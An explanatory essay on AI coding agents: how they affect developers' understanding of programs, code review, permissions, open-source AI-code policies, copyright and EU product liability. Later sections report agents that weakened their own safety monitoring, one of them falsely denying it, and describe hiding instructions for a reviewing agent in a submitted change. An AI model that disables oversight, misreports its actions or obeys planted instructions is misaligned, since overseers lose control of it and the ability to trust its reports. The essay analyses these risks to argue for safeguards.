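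Programmers report both effects. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents reported significant learning benefits from AI, and the same share named reduced understanding of generated code as a problem. The two are compatible, since someone can learn a new language from an agent and still not know how the feature it built last week works. This loss of understanding may matter most for beginners. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) lists "a real apprenticeship crisis" among the main findings of a retreat on the future of software development, and Naur thought a program's theory survives through apprenticeship.

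### Fines that come back every November

Suppose a library in New York uses a lending program that agents wrote for people who have since left. The library closes at 8 p.m. One November, members start complaining about fines for books they returned on the due date. Three times over the winter, the staff ask an agent to fix the problem. Each time, it changes how the program calculates fines, and the tests, which use dates without times, all pass. The complaints stop in March, and everyone credits the third repair, but they start again in November.

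The program takes the date from a server set to Universal Time, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter and four in summer. A book returned at 7:30 p.m. in January therefore gets the next day's date. In summer, even a book returned at 7:59 p.m. gets the right date.

Someone with the theory of the program would know which clock it uses and would probably think of it once the complaints began to come and go with the seasons. A current agent might well find the cause too if the request mentioned that all the fines were for evening returns. The staff leave this out because they don't know that the time matters, and when the clocks change and the complaints stop, they think the repair worked.

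Their ignorance would matter much less if the desk recorded a receipt with the local date for every return. An agent could use the receipts as an oracle, comparing them with the program's records. It could find that the mismatches were all after seven in winter and keep working until a whole year of returns matched, without anyone at the library needing to know what Universal Time is.

But suppose the library then installs an after-hours return box. A book that staff find on Tuesday morning may have gone in on Monday evening, and there is no receipt, so somebody has to decide which day counts. Then somebody has to find every part of the program that uses the return date, which may include reminders and the waiting list as well as fines. An agent can search for them, but the staff can't tell whether it found them all.

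### Repeating Naur's compiler story as an experiment

Naur's story involved one group A and one group B, but agents make it possible to repeat the story many times. Researchers could take about 30 programs whose original developers are still available and have agents make 20 extensions to each, with a new session for each extension. Some agents would get only the code and documents, some would also keep notes from session to session, and others could question the original developers. Experienced programmers new to the code would make the same extensions without AI.

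The original developers would then judge, without knowing who had made each change, whether it used the program's structure or patched around it. The researchers would also compare how much work the first and last extensions took. If agents with only the text preserved the structure as well as those that could ask questions, Naur was wrong about what documents can convey, at least to a machine.

To test whether human understanding helps, the researchers could have two sets of teams maintain similar programs with agents for a year. One set would follow Storey's rule that somebody must understand every change, and the other would rely on tests. Both would then face faults that their agents had already failed to fix, some with an oracle to check answers against and some without. The researchers could then compare any time the first set saved on those faults with the time it had spent reading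 changes during the year.

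## How the description affects checking, permissions and responsibility

Teams can't wait for such an experiment before deciding whether somebody must understand every change. Their decision depends partly on whether they think of an agent as autocomplete, a compiler or a contractor. Taken literally, the three descriptions recommend the following:

| | Checking | Permissions | Who answers for a fault |
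|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced autocomplete | Read every line | The tool proposes and a person applies each change | The programmer who accepted the line |
| Higher-level language | Read the specification and none of the code | The tool writes the program and does nothing else | The author of the specification, or the toolmaker if the translation is wrong |
| New kind of construction | Run acceptance tests and audit samples | The tool may take the actions that people agreed to beforehand | Whoever commissioned and accepted the program |

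The second row is safe only if the tool preserves the meaning of what it translates. Compilers do this, but agents may not. The other two rows are workable, and a team can use one for its payment code and the other for an internal chart.

### Whether a label changes trust and blame

If descriptions influence behaviour, people should treat the same work differently when its description changes. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, who each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the engineer read that the author had used AI, and whether the author appeared to be a beginner or a very senior engineer.

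The AI label made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author. They did rate identical code as worse, less readable and less secure when the seniority label made it seem to come from a beginner. The researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed the AI label, so some may have overlooked it.

Earlier studies found a penalty for using AI. In one cited by Butler and colleagues, reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft participants had used it to write code. The penalty may therefore fade as more reviewers use AI.

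*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Singh and colleagues told 385 developers that a proposed change came either from a person or from AI. Again, the label had no clear effect on whether developers accepted the change, but they accepted more wrong changes when the code was complicated.

People describe their own behavior differently in surveys. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they review pull requests written mostly by AI and those written by people. About 65% reported less initial trust in the AI-written ones. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for one written by a person.

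Part of the difference may come from the wording. The Microsoft label described a person who had used AI, while the survey question was about code that AI had mostly written. People also don't always review code the way they say they do. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), developers who thought of AI as a junior colleague were more likely to describe reviewing its code carefully, but when researchers watched them code, they didn't consistently ask the AI to attend to security.

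The best-known experiment on calling AI a "tool" or an "employee" comes from outside programming. In the preliminary paper *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had 813 managers in finance and human resources look for planted errors in budgets or job descriptions. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from an employee they supervised, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex.

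Across all the managers, the labels had no significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. When these managers believed that an AI employee had written the drafts:

- their accuracy score, which combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their flags that were right, fell from 0.44 to about 0.37;
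- they asked for a second review about 72% of the time instead of 50%, although an unnecessary request cost them money;
- they assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

About 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at such organisations. If that share held in the experiment, the group had only about 190 managers, divided among three labels. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers caught 18% fewer errors under the "employee" label but doesn't mention that the effect was confined to this group.

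The shift in blame at least matches how some managers talk. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, describes a manager whose organisation has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. An agent can't be disciplined, so a person still has to answer for the mistake.

Other research outside programming is inconclusive. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people playing a cooperation game had similar trust in their partner whether it was labelled as human or as AI. Most of those with an AI partner wouldn't have blamed it for failures. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) predicts that people who approve loans alongside an AI will take more of the blame for a bad outcome than those who work with a human colleague, which is the opposite of the prediction about AI employees.

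None of these experiments used the labels "autocomplete", "compiler" or "contractor" with programmers. The evidence from programming suggests that a label alone changes little among people who use AI every day. The effects were stronger in a group whose organisations had already given AI a place in the hierarchy. A description probably matters most once an organisation turns it into a rule about who checks what.

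### The dispute over code review

The most contested of these rules is that a person must review every change. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that software teams should drop it. Monperrus thinks agents can now find defects, enforce a team's style, explain changes and keep colleagues informed at least as well as human reviewers, and for less money. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review.

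The paper's best argument is that human review was never as good as people assumed. Studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of a change, and seldom catch deep logical errors. With agents, reviewers face hundreds of lines at a time and tend to approve them because the code looks right and the tests pass. As agents write more, the review queue grows and reviewers read even less carefully. Requiring human review may then delay a team's work without protecting it from errors.

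Monperrus's proposal is less drastic than the paper's title suggests. Other agents would review the code, and people would step in when an agent is unsure. People would still have to approve new architecture, high-risk changes and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

The paper contains no new data, and much of its evidence concerns how well agents repair code rather than how well they find faults in someone else's code. *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a benchmark of real pull requests on which four review agents together handled only about 40% of the tasks. The agents often raised different points from the human reviewers, so the low score may partly reflect disagreement about what matters. Still, Vaughan's conclusion that agents complement human reviewers fits the result better than the claim that agents can replace them.

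Another objection is that an agent may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose, with invented figures, that one reviewer misses 20% of faults. If a second reviewer also misses 20%, but its misses are unrelated to the first one's, the two together miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

If the second reviewer misses half of whatever the first one missed, they miss

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%.

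If both have exactly the same blind spots, they miss 20%, and the second review adds nothing. Monperrus acknowledges the problem and recommends using several models, including specialised ones for security.

The team that develops Claude Code at Anthropic makes extensive use of agent review but has not taken that advice. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes the team's process. Claude runs the tests, several agents look for bugs, and others vote on which findings are real. A classifier then sorts changes by risk to decide how much more review each one needs. Every AI reviewer is a Claude model. In paddo's own work, a second model, possibly from another company, reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them.

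Those 51 changes come from one programmer's logs. They don't show how many of the bugs another session of Claude would have found, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from using a different model rather than from looking again. But 29 out of 51 is too many to dismiss, and trying a second model takes little effort.

The Claude Code team's own results are encouraging. From June to September 2026, its merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that it had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. If the number of merged changes exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts changed by a factor of

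2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

So each change became safer, but the team may still have had about 20% more bad changes to undo. Reverts also leave out faults that nobody noticed.

Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims to minimize human review time without raising reverts or incidents. This is a sensible target for faults that appear quickly, but it could miss slower harm, such as code that gets harder to change or a team that forgets why the program works as it does. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. In Naur's view, that would be a serious loss, although few people ever had a complete model of any program that large.

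Willison quotes the team's argument that asking "did a human read the code?" is a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. That seems right. Looking at the page is a better check than reading the code if the library's agent changes a button's colour. But a reviewer should read the code if the agent changes who may see members' addresses, because visiting the page as an ordinary member may not reveal a mistake.

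Crosley takes a similar position in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, agreeing with Monperrus that agents have taken over the line-by-line search for defects but disagreeing that this makes review unnecessary. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the right amount of review depends on who relies on the software, since a lone developer without users has a different problem from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. In another essay, Osmani quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who no longer reads most of his code. Osmani warns that people who skip review only postpone the work unless they have built other ways to catch faults.

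Public projects have a further reason to keep human reviewers. A stranger who submits a change can hide instructions in it for the reviewing agent, such as a false comment that the security team has already approved the code. An agent might obey instructions that a person would find suspicious. Monperrus admits that nobody has a complete defence against such attacks. They are less of a concern inside a company, where anyone who tried one could lose their job.

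### Laxer review with and without agents

Critics also worry that working with agents makes people careless about review in general. In a study for ESEM, a conference on empirical software engineering, Awan (2026) used 11 measures to track how 669 developers in 103 projects coded, tested and reviewed before and after they adopted agents. After adoption, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

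The study doesn't show that agents caused the decline. Its control group was 228 developers from projects with no agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way. Awan therefore concludes that the decline reflects wider changes in software development.

The comparison also doesn't fully rule out AI as a cause. Developers in the control projects may have used chat assistants, or agents that left no trace in the project. AI may also have affected all the projects in some other way, such as through pressure to release software faster, and a comparison of projects with and without agents wouldn't show an effect common to both.

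One large difference remained in pull request descriptions, which were 76.8% longer among developers who adopted agents. These developers also tested their code slightly more and showed no sign of putting less effort into coding. Longer descriptions are weak evidence of extra care, since an agent can write them.

Other evidence on carelessness is mixed. In public projects studied by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, people merged over half of agents' pull requests without human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for human pull requests. But the same paper cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents. Both could be true if projects adopted stricter rules while the people applying them grew more relaxed.

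Even a reviewed change may not have had an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

### What an agent may do without asking

Review prevents damage only if it happens before a change takes effect. If Copilot suggests a line that would delete a library's loan records, the records are safe until somebody accepts the line and runs the program. An agent with access to the records can delete them itself, and if nobody reviews the deletion first, the library will need a backup to restore them.

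Much of what agents do is as harmless as a suggestion. If an agent damages a copy of the lending program, the library can throw the copy away. The danger comes from actions that affect something outside the copy before anyone has looked at them, such as changing live records, spending money or sending 500 members a notice about fines, because rejecting the pull request doesn't undo them.

If a library made an agent that takes 200 actions a day ask before each one, whoever had to answer would soon start clicking "yes" without reading the questions. If only five of the 200 actions could do lasting damage, it is safer to allow the others and check those five carefully. The agent shouldn't choose those five itself. The library can keep the agent's login from reaching live records, which protects the records even if the agent misunderstands its task.

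The autocomplete description can mislead people about permissions because it suggests that nothing happens until they approve it. The compiler description can mislead them too, because a compiler only turns source code into a program, and its users don't have to worry that it will send emails. A contractor is the closest comparison, since people are used to giving a contractor the key to one room. But a contractor would usually know from custom and law to leave an unlocked filing cabinet alone, and a coding assistant may not recognize a similar limit.

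Agents can misjudge what they are permitted to do even when nobody has tried to trick them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents, disclosed by OpenAI in October, in which an agent doing ordinary coding work weakened the systems that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told the user that it had not weakened them.

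OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why its agents disabled their own safety monitors. It said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to complete their tasks, but according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), it hadn't determined whether they tended to evade monitoring.

The difference affects how far to trust the models, but the first precaution is the same in both cases. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own monitoring, whatever it concludes about its instructions. Businesses have a similar rule that the person who pays the bills doesn't also audit the accounts. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for its models to disable. Because of the false denial, people also need a record of an agent's actions that doesn't come from the agent.

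Someone with the compiler view might blame the incidents on unclear instructions and write better ones. That would help a little, but people asking for a routine repair don't think to list every safeguard that still applies, and a list long enough to cover them all would be easy to misread.

### AI-written code at AI laboratories

These permissions matter most where agents work on the software that controls other agents. Osmani (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. O'Reilly gives the same figure for all of Anthropic's code, which is a much broader claim. In July, Willison (2026) reported in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude work from Slack, was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

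Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported in March that code output per engineer had also tripled in a year, a 200% increase. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day would now deliver 300, of which Claude writes 90%, so the engineer writes only 30. The line counts are made up, but they show why a laboratory can't expect its engineers to read everything as closely as they once read their own code.

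As a harness, Claude Code controls which actions an agent may take and when it has to ask for approval. A fault in its permissions code could let agents act without approval on every user's computer. Agents wrote much of Claude Code and also do most of the reviewing.

The same concern applies to the programs that laboratories use to train, test and monitor their models. If an agent introduces a small mistake into a safety test, so that the test passes some models it should fail, the laboratory may release a faulty model, use that model to write the next version of the test, and have it review the result. An ordinary bug could cause this without any intent on the agent's part, and the bug could last a long time because the test meant to reveal faults would miss them.

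Laboratories therefore have good reason to review the code around their safeguards more strictly than other code. They could use a human reviewer who doesn't depend on an agent's summary, or a reviewing model from another company. The Claude Code team's risk tiers could include such requirements, as long as the agents can't edit the rules that assign each change to a tier.

### A ban on AI code or a named human

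Someone also has to be responsible for the code once it is in use. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) observes that responsibility is clear when a developer includes a change suggested by an assistant, since the developer remains formally responsible. It is less clear when an agent finds the relevant bug report, edits several files, updates the tests and opens the pull request itself. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one.

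Some open-source projects avoid the question by refusing AI-written code. The council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted to ban it in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, presumes AI-generated code has copyright problems and requires written approval for it. In June 2025, QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, adopted a policy of declining AI-generated contributions.

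QEMU's reason involves the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short legal statement in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. QEMU's policy is that people can't credibly certify this for a model's output, because the output's legal status is unsettled and the model may have reproduced someone else's code.

The Linux kernel uses the same certificate but allows people to submit AI-assisted code. Only a human may sign the certificate, and that person must review the code, check that its licence is compatible and take full responsibility for it. The rules also ask contributors to name the AI tool they used. LLVM, a collection of compiler software, also requires a human who has read the code and can answer questions about it.

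Rahman and colleagues find that most project policies are closer to Linux's, permitting AI but requiring disclosure, human involvement and accountability. They cite evidence that projects with a policy have more disclosure and more discussion during review, though the projects that write policies may also be the most attentive.

A ban is simpler and saves reviewers the work of judging AI-written code, if people obey it. But a careful contributor can hide the use of AI, so the projects depend on honesty whether they ban it or permit it. Permitting AI gives people less reason to lie about using it. However, a contributor's signature is only useful if they understand the code, because somebody who signs for 2,000 unread lines can accept the blame for a fault without being able to fix it.

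Neither kind of rule depends much on what people call the tool. QEMU's policy applies equally whether AI completed one line or wrote the whole change, because the policy is about where the text came from. The distinction doesn't matter under the Linux rules either, because the same human is responsible in both cases. Gentoo's ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself, so Gentoo can still distribute programs whose developers used AI, and the Linux kernel is one of the programs it distributes.

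### Who owns code that an agent wrote

US copyright law protects only what humans create. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine can't be the author of a work. The US Copyright Office's January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, explains what the human authorship requirement means for people who use AI.

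The report distinguishes between using AI to assist a person's creativity and using it as a substitute. Using AI for assistance doesn't reduce the person's copyright protection. But if the AI determines how the work expresses its ideas, that material has no copyright. With current technology, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to count as the author. People can still hold copyright in the parts they wrote, the changes they made, and a creative selection or arrangement of AI-written parts. The Office decides these questions case by case.

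The compiler comparison affects who owns the code, and the Copyright Office's position goes against it. The Office treats source code and the machine code compiled from it as two forms of the same program, so whoever owns one owns the other. If an English prompt were source code in this sense, its author would also own the Python that an agent wrote from it. But the prompt leaves most of the expression to the agent, so its author may own the prompt, if it is long and original enough, and still not own the program.

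A programmer who writes a program and accepts an occasional completed line has a much stronger claim to copyright. The law roughly follows the division between autocomplete and delegated construction, but the test is how much of the expression a human controlled, so calling Claude Code "autocomplete" on the registration form would not help. Applicants must disclose any AI-generated part that is more than trivial, which is one more reason to keep a record of who or what wrote each line.

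Whether the code is copyrighted matters little to the library. Copyright has never covered the rule that a book is due after a month, and a three-line function may be too simple for copyright whether a person or an AI wrote it. It could matter more to a software company, because a competitor who lawfully obtained purely AI-written code could copy it without infringing copyright, although contracts and trade-secret law may still protect it. A lack of copyright also weakens open-source licences that require people to share their changes, because those licences rely on someone owning the copyright.

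### Who pays when the software does harm

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly defines software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They do have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

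The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or has someone else design or make it and sells it under their own name. A company that sells a program is therefore responsible for it whether its employees typed the code, accepted completions or gave the whole job to an agent, just as a carmaker is responsible for welding done by robots.

The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. If AI-written software doubles a patient's dose and the patient falls ill, they may have a claim under the directive. An employee whose payslip is €200 short or a library member charged an unfair fine has no claim under it, though both may have rights under employment, contract or consumer law.

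It also leaves out free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who signs off on an AI-written change to such a project doesn't become liable as a manufacturer. If a company builds the project's code into a medical product and sells it, the company is liable for defects in that code too.

A company may be in a worse legal position if it doesn't know how its program works. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. If the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, the court can also presume a defect that seems likely. A company that had AI agents write and review everything, and kept no records, may have no evidence to offer in response.

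The company that makes a coding agent is a manufacturer too, but of the agent. It is less clear whether an injured patient could also claim from that company, because the agent wrote the prescribing software but is not part of it. A court would have to decide whether the agent itself was defective and caused the harm.

In a product liability case, the description could matter. When courts judge whether a product is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, they consider how the manufacturer presented it, including its instructions. A company that tells users to check its assistant's suggestions creates different expectations from one that advertises a replacement for the engineering team. But a warning to check the output can't make a defective product safe, so a company can't avoid liability just by calling its agent autocomplete.
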